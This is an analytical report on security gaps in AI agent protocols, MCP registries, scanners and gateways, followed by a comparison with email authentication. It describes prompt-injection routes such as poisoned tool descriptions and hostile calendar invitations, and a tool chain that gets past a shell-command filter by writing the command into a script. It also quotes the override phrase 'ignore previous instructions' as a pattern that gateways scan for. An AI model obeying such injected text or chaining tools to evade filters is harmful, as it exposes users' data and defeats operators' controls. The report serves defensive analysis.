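The Agent Network Protocol had the strongest built-in security in the study, including verifiable identities and encryption. In the two combinations that included it, knowing exactly who sent a message still did not make the contents safe or limit what the sender could delegate, so a company cannot solve the delegation problem by buying better identity checks.

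The evidence for this part is weaker than the total suggests. The team ran or inspected real software for only two of the eight combinations: chained MCP servers, and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. It only modeled the other six, including MCP with A2A, because it had no production bridge to test.

The finding that 30 of 43 obligations were broken also depends heavily on which obligations were on the list. AgentRFC had found violations of 20 out of 21 in five combinations of protocols. The later study added three combinations, and its total includes 12 controls, which check, for instance, that a bridge doesn't invent a login or hide a record of delegation. If those 12 account for most of the 13 obligations that held, the combinations failed nearly every test for an attack path. The share of broken obligations fell from 95% to 70% between March and June, probably more because the list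 changed than because the protocols improved.

### Small models, chosen checks and old versions

The models are very small. AgentRFC's had two or three agents and two capabilities, and AgentThread's largest had a handful of sessions, tools and messages. Their size matters more for passes than for failures, because an attack that needs three agents remains possible with more, while a property that holds for three may fail in a larger system.

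A counterexample can still come from a mistake in the model. In the A2A case, the researchers included an attacker who delegates too much, and TLC confirmed that no rule prevented this. A careful reader of the specification could have reached the same conclusion, but the model also provides a precise sequence of steps that someone can try on an SDK.

The totals also depend on which checks were chosen. AgentRFC's version of the audit check requires at least one audit record for every message. All the protocols failed it, and HTTP would too. AgentThread marks content integrity as not applicable to A2A, although A2A messages also carry text that a model reads. It passes A2A on attesting to capabilities, while A2ABreak lists unverified skills among its eleven flaws. The two teams seem to have checked different things about the same card. Regulators should not use these totals to rank protocols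 by safety.

Papers can even differ on which protocol they are checking. AgentRFC discusses an "Agent Negotiation Protocol", describes it as the least mature of its five protocols and criticises its sessions as vague. Three months later, AgentThread treats ANP as the Agent Network Protocol, passes it on sessions and praises its security mechanisms. AgentRFC's results for ANP are best ignored.

The study also tested old versions of both protocols. It tested MCP's SDK 1.26.0 against the November 2025 specification. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so the result about a credential that outlives its session no longer applies as stated, though a token can still outlast the conversation that needed it. The A2A tests used SDK 0.3.25, which predates version 1.0 of the protocol. The 1.0 text still lacks the subset rule, but it recommends audit trails and a means of revoking credentials, so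 under the study's classification two of A2A's hardening gaps would now be unmet recommendations.

### Named owners without tools

AgentThread also recorded which party the specification makes responsible for each control and whether the SDK enforces it. The 35 records cover four protocols, leaving out the Agent Communication Protocol because it is archived. In 18 of the 32 gaps in these records, the specification assigned the duty to someone but the SDK provided no mechanism for carrying it out. The identity check in the Agent Network Protocol was the only security-relevant control with both a responsible party and SDK enforcement. No protocol made anyone responsible for bridges.

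This is direct evidence that naming an owner is not enough, but what the 18 mean depends on the duty. Users may still be asked for consent when an SDK has no mechanism for it, since hosts such as VS Code prompt anyway. For duties of this kind, a missing mechanism means that each vendor has to build the protection from scratch, which many will not do. A missing mechanism is a more serious sign for a duty such as sanitizing tool output, where the data passes through the SDK.

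Responsibility is harder to assign at the bridge between two protocols than within either one. A researcher who finds a bug in an SDK can report it to the maintainers. If the researcher instead finds that MCP output can widen authority in A2A, there are two sets of maintainers, and each can fairly answer that its own protocol worked as written. The bridge operator may not know that it has a duty to address the problem. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is why such failures persist after ordinary disclosure. Companies now sell gateways that can be placed at the bridge, but someone still has to decide which flows a gateway should block.

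### Defect or design choice

A2A's developers can reply that they left these matters out on purpose. Google's May 2025 specification already made the receiving server responsible for authorizing requests. In the current version, authorization boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol", and AGNTCY calls the omission deliberate. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a security vendor's guide, describes A2A as "robust and secure by design" and compares it with HTTPS, where safety also depends on how people build and run both ends.

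Part of the disagreement is about labels. Lotfi and colleagues decided in advance that vague delegation to implementers does not count as an intentional exclusion, so they could hardly have accepted this reply. Zheng and Zhang were more cautious and suggested that researchers present A2A's missing delegation rule as a feature request. The label matters less than whether the party left with the duty can carry it out.

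Leaving the meaning of permissions undefined is often justified. A hospital's agent and a calendar agent have no common list of operations, and a list that suited both would be too vague to protect either. The rule that delegated permissions must be a subset of the delegator's works only if software can compare the permissions. A request such as "Sort out Thursday" is neither a subset nor a superset of `calendar.read`. If A2A made this rule mandatory, a receiving agent could not test most messages against it.

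The reply fails for information that has to pass from one company to another. However strict a policy C's operator adopts, it can't know what A gave B, because nothing C receives contains that information. By contrast, a browser using HTTPS can check a website's identity because the site sends a certificate in a standard form during the connection.

Implementers are already filling the gap in their own ways. Microsoft (2026) describes a system in which a coordinator passes requests to specialist agents and can include the user's ID in the message metadata. This is reasonable when one organization runs every agent, but an outside agent could write any ID in that field. Under A2A's guidance, implementers should treat extension data from external parties as untrusted.

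Most of the pieces of a common solution exist. The IETF's *AI-Auth*, a July 2026 Internet-Draft, describes how agents can use existing standards so that the user's identity survives delegation and appears in audit trails. Lotfi and colleagues propose recording the chain of agents in a signed token based on an established OAuth standard. AGNTCY outlines a similar token that names the user, each agent, the task and the permitted action, but its software does not yet issue one.

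AGNTCY also proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. The declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do, since otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it. Agents that do not support the extension would ignore it. But A2A lets an operator mark an extension as required on its agent's card, so a cautious company could require this one without waiting for everyone else to adopt it.

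So leaving the content of a permission undefined is defensible, but leaving the means of passing it on undefined is much less so. A credential's issuer can set its scope and expiry, and the receiving agent's operator can enforce them, but only A2A's maintainers can define a standard place for every agent to find the record of who delegated what. For bridges between A2A and MCP, no single body could assign the duty while separate projects ran the two protocols. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which could publish a shared rule for what a bridge may pass between them and who must log it.

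## Gateways, scanners and registries as third-party protection

An operator who does not want to wait for client vendors or protocol maintainers to add protection can get it from a third party. When the laptop assistant's user wants a new calendar server, a registry controls whether the server is listed. A scanner inspects the server before anyone connects to it. A gateway inspects each call between the client and the server while the assistant is running.

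| Add-on | What it can see | What it misses | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The publisher's identity, a description and where to get the server | The code, unless someone reviews it, and everything after listing | The registry's backers or a marketplace's owner |
| Scanner | Tool descriptions, source code or both | Later changes, and combinations with other servers | The operator or marketplace, largely in staff time spent on alerts |
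| Gateway | Each call and response that passes through it | Most local servers, other traffic that avoids it, and the user's original request | The operator, in licences, hosting and upkeep |

### What the official registry checks

The official MCP Registry stores only descriptions of servers. The calendar server's developer submits a name, a short description and either the location of a package on a site such as npm or the web address of a remote server. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry checks that the developer controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. An impostor therefore cannot publish under a calendar company's domain, but could register a similar one and publish under that.

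The Model Context Protocol registry leaves code scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Its *Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed server's entry stays readable with the status "deleted", so each marketplace has to notice the change and remove its own copy. Unlike a browser vendor with its own extension store, the maintainers cannot stop a host from installing a server they have removed.

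The registry, which is still in preview, is described as a community project with little capacity to moderate. The security company Socket quotes Antanavicius, a registry maintainer, who put off code scanning and defences against tool poisoning until after the first version.

This division leaves a gap when a remote server has no public package for npm to scan, because only the marketplace is left to check it. Nine of 11 marketplaces accepted OX Security's harmless trial server, which is consistent with this gap, though a marketplace that looked only for working malware might reasonably have found nothing wrong with it. OX's announcement doesn't name the marketplaces or describe their checks. The result is fair evidence that many marketplaces list servers without much review, but it does not measure how much real malware they would accept or how quickly they would remove it.

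OX advises users to install servers only from official directories and gives GitHub's registry as its example. The MCP maintainers also name GitHub's registry as more closely moderated than their own. A reader who took "official" to mean the official MCP Registry would be using a list whose maintainers disclaim moderation.

Docker runs a stricter catalogue. It pins servers to a particular revision of their source code, and a nightly job submits newer revisions as changes that reviewers can audit. If somebody reads those changes, a developer cannot alter the listed code unnoticed.

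### What a scanner can find before use

Some scanners read only the tool list that a server returns. They can find hidden instructions in tool descriptions, as in the WhatsApp attack, but not harmful behaviour in the tools' code. Other scanners read the source code, if the operator can get it. Either way, the result applies only to the version scanned.

Harm that comes from combining tools is harder to find. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One writes files, and the other runs shell commands but refuses dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a script and the second to run the script. A scanner that checks the tools separately can miss this attack because it finds only a file writer and a command runner with a working filter.

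The team built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, which uses language models to propose such chains and fixed checks to discard implausible ones. It reported 20 chains on 100 servers sampled from a collection of 10,121, and the team reproduced 19 in a sandbox. The last step alone never caused the harm, which is good evidence that the harm depended on the combination of steps. Three existing scanners (Semgrep, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's mcp-scanner) reported no chains. One chain made a widely used browser-automation server upload a local file to an attacker's site. The server's vendor first considered this outside the project's security scope, then patched the file handling about two weeks later.

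SCAN-MCP links only tools on the same server, so it would miss the earlier mailbox example, whose two tools come from different servers.

### How often scanners are right

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on about 1,900 agent sessions that used MCP servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered sessions and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. It ran offline with pattern rules, read only the tool lists, and missed reworded injections and changes confined to the code. A second product, which watches programs as they run, flagged every session because its default rules were meant for ordinary servers.

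*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers that change after publication, checked its own scanner against 414 manual labels. Just over half of the scanner's alerts were correct. The share was 79% to 93% for problems with a narrow signature in the code, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but only 17% to 24% for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value.

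Other tests cover skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Scanning them is similar to scanning MCP servers. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared three scanners with a simple classifier trained on word frequencies. *After the Party* (2026) studied three scanners on the skill marketplace of OpenClaw, a personal agent.

| Test | Scanner | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Alerts that were right |
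|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Cisco, offline | 15.9% | 16.3% | – |
| Zha and colleagues | Semgrep | – | – | 19.2% |
| Zha and colleagues | AI-Infra-Guard | – | – | 36.7% |
| Zha and colleagues | SCAN-MCP, their own | – | – | 82.7% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Its own | – | – | 56% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% | – |
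| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% | – |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | – |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | – |
| *After the Party* | Three marketplace scanners | 22% to 61% | – | 51% to 75% |

SCAN-MCP, which was tested by its own developers, has the best figure in the last column. They counted an alert as correct only if they could reproduce the harm, which is a demanding standard, but nobody knows how many flaws SCAN-MCP missed. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP did not report. Zha and colleagues also tested Cisco's scanner in a mode that compares each tool's code with its description. That mode produced only two alerts, both wrong, which is too few to judge it by.

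Running several scanners gives only limited protection. In *After the Party*, the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings they all covered, and reviewers judged that about 24% of the cases no scanner had flagged deserved a flag. Some disagreement is legitimate because scanners look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of a skill registry, found that no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of their combined alerts, but VirusTotal's engines look for malware in bundled code, while SkillSpector assesses what a skill discloses and what authority it takes. A marketplace that relied on only one scanner would let through whatever that scanner missed.

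### One call through Microsoft's gateway

A gateway does not have to predict what a server will do, because it can inspect the actual messages. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification from July 2025, describes one in detail. When the assistant calls the calendar tool, the gateway goes through these checks in order:

1. It refuses the call if the tool is on the operator's list of denied tools.
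2. If the operator has set a list of allowed tools, it refuses any tool not on that list.
3. If the operator has marked the tool as sensitive, it requests approval through a function the operator supplies, and refuses if there is no such function.
4. It refuses the call if the agent has used up its budget, by default 100 calls in five minutes.

Otherwise it forwards the call. The third check could obtain the consent that most hosts in Yao and colleagues' study never asked for, but the approver receives only the agent's identity, the tool's name and the inputs, not the user's request.

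In a second inspection, the gateway scans the calendar server's response for markers that imitate system instructions, phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", credentials, personal data, and web addresses that carry sensitive data. By default it blocks a response that contains any of these. An operator can instead choose to redact the suspect text, or to log the problem and let the response through.

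These rules would probably stop a crude version of the hostile invitation, but a polite request to forward some emails might not match any pattern. They would also stop harmless entries, because email addresses count as personal data and the default, read literally, blocks any calendar entry that lists Dana's address. An operator would soon change the setting, but the mildest alternative, logging, would also let hostile invitations through.

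Apart from counting calls, the gateway mostly checks each message separately. It scans only responses for web addresses that carry sensitive data. It checks outgoing calls, such as the page request in the mailbox example, for dangerous patterns in general. The gateway would handle both the mailbox search and the page request, but no rule in the draft connects them.

### Refusing on error

A gateway can crash, time out or lose contact with a service it depends on. Microsoft requires every component to refuse when this happens. If the response scanner fails, for example, the gateway blocks the response. A gateway that let calls through on error would give attackers a reason to overload it.

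The draft departs from this rule in a few places. One component looks up known vulnerabilities in a public database. If the database is unreachable, the component returns an empty list, just as it does for a package with no known vulnerabilities. Microsoft describes this as failing closed and requires a log entry, but software that reads only the list would treat the package as clean.

Another component compares a server's tools with an earlier snapshot. If it has no snapshot, it stores the current tools as the baseline and reports no change, so later comparisons use malicious tools as the baseline if the server was malicious from the start. A separate scan of new tools might catch the problem first. An empty list of allowed tools permits every tool, although the draft's design principles deny unknown agents access until somebody grants it.

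The draft also rates a changed tool description as critical in its check for tools that turn malicious after approval, but as only informational in its snapshot comparison. The critical rating seems right, given the danger of tool poisoning. An implementer could correct all of these problems, but an operator who relied on the phrase "fail closed" would not know to look for them.

### What a comparison of seven gateways found

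*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways in their default settings. Four present every available tool to the model at once, and the other three let the model search for the tools it needs. The team ran 150 attacks in which hostile text reached the model through a tool or through data the tool returned. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time on average when the gateway presented every tool and 30.9% when the model searched for tools.

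Nearly all of the difference came from hostile tools, because a model doesn't read the description of a tool it never retrieves. The designs performed about equally against hostile text in returned data, such as the calendar invitation. A gateway that scans responses, as Microsoft's draft requires, might do better, but the team selected gateways for how they present tools and did not test response scanning separately.

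A low attack success rate can also reflect agents failing at most tasks. With GPT-5.1, an older model, one gateway had an attack success rate of only 11.3%, but its agents completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. Every result comes from a single run. The comparison has no condition without a gateway, so it cannot show how much protection a gateway adds. Zheng and colleagues describe the seven products as widely deployed but do not say how many organizations run them, and the share of MCP traffic that passes through any gateway is unclear.

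### Traffic that avoids the gateway

A gateway on the company's network never receives the messages between a host and a local server. According to *Exposed by Design*, local servers may make up most MCP deployments. An operator can wrap each local server in a small proxy, but only on machines it manages and for servers it knows about. Employees can also connect to remote servers that nobody has approved.

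The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats these unapproved servers as blind spots. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), whose contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google and Cisco, recommends that organizations keep an inventory of their servers and search automatically for unapproved ones. It also advises them to install only servers they have reviewed and whose signatures they have verified, and to run local servers in a sandbox. The guidance suggests gateways mainly for centralizing logging and similar functions. It also suggests locking a host's approval prompt so that ordinary staff cannot turn it off.

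This advice is sensible, but the operator has to do most of the work. A bank can probably maintain an inventory and a signing policy and use the hardware-isolated execution that the Coalition also recommends, but a company with five employees probably cannot.

Some failures also happen inside a provider's service, where customers' add-ons can't prevent them. The Coalition cites a May 2025 flaw in Asana's MCP service that let data cross between organizations and affected up to 1,000 of them. A customer's gateway might have logged that customer's requests, but only Asana could separate its customers' data.

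### The case for add-ons and against them

One advantage of add-ons is speed. Microsoft published its draft about nine months before the MCP project set up a group for the same kind of interception. OX added detection of unsafe local server settings to its products while the official SDKs still accepted any command. Add-ons can also be tailored to each organization. A hospital may want to block every kind of outgoing message that a marketing firm needs to send, so no protocol could set one list of allowed tools for both.

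Competition should improve these products, but it works poorly when customers cannot tell a good scanner from a bad one. Vendors may also compete over what is easiest to build. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) assigned each known attack to the earliest layer with enough authority and information to prevent it, then rated 13 defences by the share of attacks each could address. No defence covered more than 38% of the attacks assigned to the host, and ten covered none of those assigned to the network connection. The ratings reflect capabilities, not measured detection. *MCP-38* (2026) found similar gaps using a different list, with five tools together covering at most 18 of 38 kinds of threat. The weak coverage at the host is unsurprising, because the client vendor controls what an outside product can see and stop there.

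The main objection is that add-ons protect only those who install them. OX described its new detections under the heading "OX Customers". Dana, whose messages are in the user's mailbox, depends on somebody else to buy an add-on.

A gateway is also a new point of failure. If it blocks calls when it fails, an outage stops every agent that uses it. It may hold a lot of private data too. Microsoft's draft requires each log entry to include the inputs of the call, so the log would contain the text of every email the assistant sends. Operators would have to protect that log at least as carefully as the mailbox.

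Critics can add that protocol maintainers feel less pressure to fix the protocol itself when somebody sells a remedy. The registry fits this pattern, since its maintainers leave scanning to marketplaces, and most of the marketplaces OX tested accepted the entry it submitted. However, the maintainers had little capacity to scan code in any case, so it is hard to say that marketplaces caused them to leave scanning out. The evidence better supports the conclusion that assigning scanning to "the ecosystem" did not get it done.

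### A standard place to attach

The maker of a filter for personal data currently has to connect it to each host or gateway separately. With five hosts and four filters, that could mean 20 integrations; a common interface would reduce that to nine. Model Context Protocol's Interceptors Working Group aims to define such an interface. Interceptors would include validators, which inspect a message and pass or fail it, and mutators, which change the message, for instance by removing personal data. Either could run inside the host's process, beside it or as a remote service.

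The first proposal dates from November 2025. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), written by developers of such an add-on, a refined version replaced it in April 2026, just after the project chartered the group. The charter still lists an accepted proposal as a goal. WorkOS, an identity software company, reports that some developers already run production systems built on the draft pattern.

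Interceptors could check some activity that a gateway misses. An interceptor running inside the host could inspect calls to local servers. The group also wants interceptors to cover operations outside MCP, such as the model's completions. If the host passed on enough of the conversation, a validator could detect that text from a private email was about to be sent out in a web address.

The charter excludes the internal workings of hosts, general-purpose proxies, and the transport's format and sessions. A client vendor would therefore still control how its own hooks work and might not call an interceptor at all. The charter lists the order in which interceptors run and an audit mode among the matters to specify, but not what a host should do when an interceptor fails to answer. Unless the final text settles this, the same interceptor failure could block a call in one product and let it through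 in another. An attacker who compromised a mutator could also rewrite every message it handles.

Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group assesses reported threats and passes them to the group responsible. Under its charter, other groups handle login mechanics and run the registry, and hardening guides for particular products fall outside protocol work altogether. The group does cover whether a tool that changes after approval is a new version, needs fresh approval or counts as a security event, a question to which Microsoft's draft gives two answers.

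A standard interface would mostly strengthen the case for add-ons, because customers could replace a poor one without rebuilding their systems. It would also make client vendors easier to check, because a customer could attach a dummy validator that fails every call and see whether the host stops. Users with no add-on would gain nothing unless their client vendor shipped the host with a validator already switched on.

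## Email authentication and the mailbox providers that enforced it

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, does not verify who sent a message. Engineers later wrote three optional standards to fill that gap: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. DMARC spread especially slowly. In 2024 and 2025, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft began requiring all three from anyone who sends their users bulk mail. Many more domains now publish the necessary records, but most DMARC records still contain no instruction for receivers to act against forgeries. Email is therefore a useful test of whether a few large companies can close the gaps in coverage that an optional standard leaves.

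### How the three checks work

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address to transfer the message, and the recipient sees the header address in the "From" line. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can forge the header address so that a message seems to come from someone the recipient trusts.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the envelope address. A domain's owner uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the sending server is on the list. A forger can get around this by putting their own domain on the envelope, which passes SPF, and a bank's address in the header.

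With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the body and some of the headers, and the signature names a domain. The receiver fetches that domain's public key from DNS and uses it to check whether the signed parts have changed. But any domain can sign, including the forger's. A missing signature also proves little, because the receiver can't tell a forgery from legitimate mail whose sender doesn't use DKIM.

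DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties both checks to the address that the recipient sees. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current procedure:

1. The receiver takes the domain from the header address and looks in DNS for a DMARC record that covers it. If there is none, DMARC does not apply.
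2. The receiver runs SPF and DKIM and notes which domain each of them verified.
3. It compares those domains with the one in the header. The message passes if at least one of them aligns.
4. If none aligns, the message fails, and the receiver decides what to do with it.

Under relaxed alignment, the two domains only need to belong to the same organization, so `foo.example.com` aligns with `news.example.com`. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

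The owner's record also contains one of three policies for messages that fail. `none` means the owner has expressed no preference. `quarantine` means the owner considers such messages suspicious, and receivers typically put them in the spam folder. `reject` means the owner considers every failure a clear sign that someone has misused the domain. Receivers do not have to follow the policy. Herr and Levine write that the final handling of a message "is always a matter of local policy".

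Owners can also request reports on mail sent in their name. Most start with `none` and use the reports to find legitimate servers they forgot to set up, which can take many months.

### A newsletter that passes and then fails

Suppose a garden shop at `shop.example` sends its newsletter through a mailing service at `mailer.example`. The service uses its own domain in the envelope sender address, so that undeliverable messages come back to it, and signs each message with a DKIM key for `shop.example`. One copy goes directly to a customer. Another goes to a gardening club's mailing list at `club.example`, which adds a footer and forwards the newsletter to the club's members.

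| Check | Copy sent to the customer | Copy sent through the club's list |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the header | `shop.example` | `shop.example` |
| SPF | Passes for `mailer.example`, which does not align | Passes for `club.example`, which does not align |
| DKIM | Passes for `shop.example`, which aligns | Fails, because the footer changed the signed text |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail |

Everyone involved has acted honestly. The signature would normally have survived if the club had forwarded the newsletter unchanged. With the footer added, delivery depends on the shop's policy and each member's mailbox provider. The failure should not affect delivery under `none`, but a provider that follows a `reject` policy will refuse the message.

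The club and its members bear most of the harm. Herr and Levine explain that list software can treat a working address as dead after repeated refusals and unsubscribe the member automatically. The shop chose the policy without the club's input, and it gains protection against forgers while losing a few readers at most.

Mailing list software has since adapted by replacing the author's address in the header with one at the list's own domain, so that the message aligns. For instance, `bob@example.com` might become `bob=example.com@user.somelist.example`. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. Developers have spent a decade on alternatives such as ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), but none has come into wide use.

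The current standard tries to shift the burden back to receivers and sending domains. A receiver MUST NOT reject a message solely because the sender's policy is `reject`, and domains whose users might post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish that policy. Herr and Levine then concede, unusually for a standard, that few receivers make any allowance for mailing lists and that the standard's advice is unlikely to change this.

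Länge and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that domain owners work towards `reject`. They rate policies by how well they stop forgeries and how much they tell the owner, so they do not count the damage to mailing lists. Their advice suits a shop that only sends newsletters and receipts, but a university whose staff post to mailing lists would do better to follow the standard.

### Publishing, asking and acting

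DMARC adoption figures can count domains that publish a record, domains whose record sets a policy of `quarantine` or `reject`, or receivers that act on that policy. The table covers the first two, with SPF for comparison. The figures up to 2020 come from a compilation in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), and those for 2025 come from a study by Kondo and others that Länge and colleagues cite. Each figure is a share of the domains on a list of the million most popular.

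| Year | SPF record | DMARC record | DMARC record asking for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.7% | 0.5% | – |
| 2015, three scans | 42.2% to 47.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% | – |
| 2018 | 49.2% | 5.1% | – |
| 2020 | 73.6% | – | – |
| 2025 | – | About 50% | Under 20% |

About half of these domains now have a DMARC record, but at least 60% of those records set the policy to `none`. That is an improvement on the almost 75% that another study found in 2021, though the two studies may have used different samples. Länge and colleagues also scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day for eight months and found that owners were moving towards stricter settings. Popular domains adopt DMARC more often than others, so adoption across the whole internet is probably lower.

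Much less is known about what receivers do. Länge and colleagues cite a study of 47 email providers. Of these, 37 had their own DMARC records but often did not enforce other domains' policies. A domain owner who publishes `reject` therefore cannot be sure that receivers will reject forged mail.

Adoption looks much higher when measured by messages instead of domains. According to Google figures from about 2013, reported by Firstpost, 74.7% of the mail arriving at Gmail already used both SPF and DKIM. A small number of organizations send most mail, and many of them had adopted the standards early. But a forger can choose any domain, including one that rarely sends mail, so the number of unprotected domains still matters.

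### What the mailbox providers required

In 2022, Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. Kumaran also announced stricter requirements for bulk senders from February 2024, and the post included a statement of support from Yahoo. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

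| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | Early 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | Anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | Domains that send over 5,000 messages a day to Microsoft's consumer mailboxes |
| SPF and DKIM | Both, and at least one must align | Both | Both must pass |
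| Weakest DMARC policy accepted | `none` | `none` | `none` |

Yahoo specifies no volume threshold for bulk senders, according to DMARCguard, a company that sells DMARC services. Mailgun, an email delivery company, reports that Marcel Becker, a product director at Yahoo, has advised anyone who regularly sends mass mailings to consider themselves a bulk sender.

Besides identity, Google's rules cover unsubscribing and spam complaints. Marketing messages must include a one-click unsubscribe link, and senders must keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a sender who reaches the bulk-sender threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. The rules do not apply to mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, which many companies use.

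Google introduced the penalties gradually. It first sent error codes explaining what was wrong, then stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. If mail does not align or lacks SPF or DKIM, Google returns an error or sends it to spam. Google's FAQ is less clear about a missing DMARC record. Its table of penalties lists only the loss of delivery support, but its list of error codes includes one for slowing down mail from domains without a record.

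Accounts also differ on how Microsoft began enforcement. Microsoft said in a notice that it would send non-compliant mail to the junk folder at first and reject it "shortly". BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported outright rejection from the first day. Microsoft evidently now rejects such mail, since its help page *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* is for senders whose messages have bounced.

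#### A standard that came after its enforcement

When the providers imposed these rules, DMARC was not an official internet standard. Its 2015 specification was an informational document written by an industry group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal and several banks, not by an IETF working group. The IETF published its own version, by Herr and Levine, as a Proposed Standard in May 2026, more than two years after Google's deadline. The new version replaces the 2015 text, changes how receivers find the record that applies to a domain, and adds the explicit advice against `reject` for domains with ordinary users.

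DMARC's formal status had little to do with its adoption. Senders complied with it, even though it wasn't binding, because Gmail might otherwise refuse their mail. Several of the companies that enforced DMARC had also helped write it, so they knew they could run the checks at scale.

### What the rules achieved

According to Google's figures for 2024, Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed best practice. These figures come from Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, which takes them from a *Forbes* article. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same change, senders still sent Gmail users roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages that year.

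These figures measure authentication rather than safety, because a spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages. The closest available figure on harm comes from another Google post, *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credits security features launched over the previous year and describes new AI filters at length, so it is unclear how much authentication contributed.

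The evidence that the rules made senders act is better. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. In an EasyDMARC survey reported in MediaPost's *Discovering DMARC*, 77% of senders who had adopted DMARC in the previous 12 months said that Google and Yahoo had influenced them. Valimail and EasyDMARC both sell DMARC services and benefit from the impression that everyone is adopting it, and Valimail gives no count for the previous 60 days. Still, the burst of new records around the deadline and the senders' own explanations are both consistent with the rules having prompted adoption.

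It is harder to say how much of the increase would have happened without the rules. The share of popular domains with a DMARC record rose about tenfold between 2018 and 2025, but some of that growth came before the rules, and Länge and colleagues attribute the increase only partly to the providers. SPF reached almost three quarters of popular domains by 2020, before these bulk-sender rules existed, so an optional standard can spread without them. SPF may have spread faster because it only requires the domain owner to publish a list.

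Senders also did little more than the rules required. Valimail reports that most email marketers published a DMARC record with the policy `none` and did not request reports. Such a record meets the providers' requirements, but the domain owner won't learn about forgeries and hasn't asked providers to block them. Gmail may still penalize a forged newsletter for failing alignment, whatever the owner's policy, but a provider that relies on the published policy will let it through.

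A government can also get organizations to adopt email authentication. In 2017 a US directive gave federal civilian agencies one year to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC and required them to move to a DMARC policy of `reject`. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of these agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months. The directive covered a small group of organizations under one authority, which makes compliance much easier to secure than on the open internet. It also set a stricter goal than the mailbox providers did. They could have required `quarantine` or `reject` too, but that would have damaged far more mailing-list traffic.

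A few large receivers got many senders to authenticate their mail and publish DMARC records, probably much faster than the senders would have done on their own. These receivers did not get most domain owners to ask for protection against forgery, because they never required it.

### Why receivers could do this

Mailbox providers were well placed to enforce authentication. They can check every message as it arrives, without trusting the sender's word, and refuse any that fail. They also benefit, because their users receive less junk. Senders have a strong reason to comply, since Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen. A small provider with the same rule would mostly have lost mail that its users wanted.

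Large companies could enforce rules in agent protocols this way only if violations are visible in the messages. They could enforce rules about access tokens, for example, but not rules about user consent. A popular host could refuse to connect to servers that lack authentication.

### What enforcement costs

#### Small senders

The threshold spares most small senders the full requirements. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from everyone, but all three standards only from bulk senders. However, the threshold is easy to cross by accident. A charity that sends a single appeal to 5,000 supporters with Gmail accounts permanently becomes a bulk sender. It may not know this, since 36.9% of the senders in Mailgun's survey were unfamiliar with the requirements.

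#### Honest mail that fails

Even a sender who sets everything up correctly can lose mail. For *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, Hager and Petrlic (2026) sent 109,649 properly authenticated test messages from six domains to Microsoft and Google mailboxes over four months. The results depended on the length of the DKIM key and the company that hosted the sender's DNS records.

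| DKIM key length | Errors with Amazon's DNS service | Errors with Cloudflare's DNS service |
|---|---|---|
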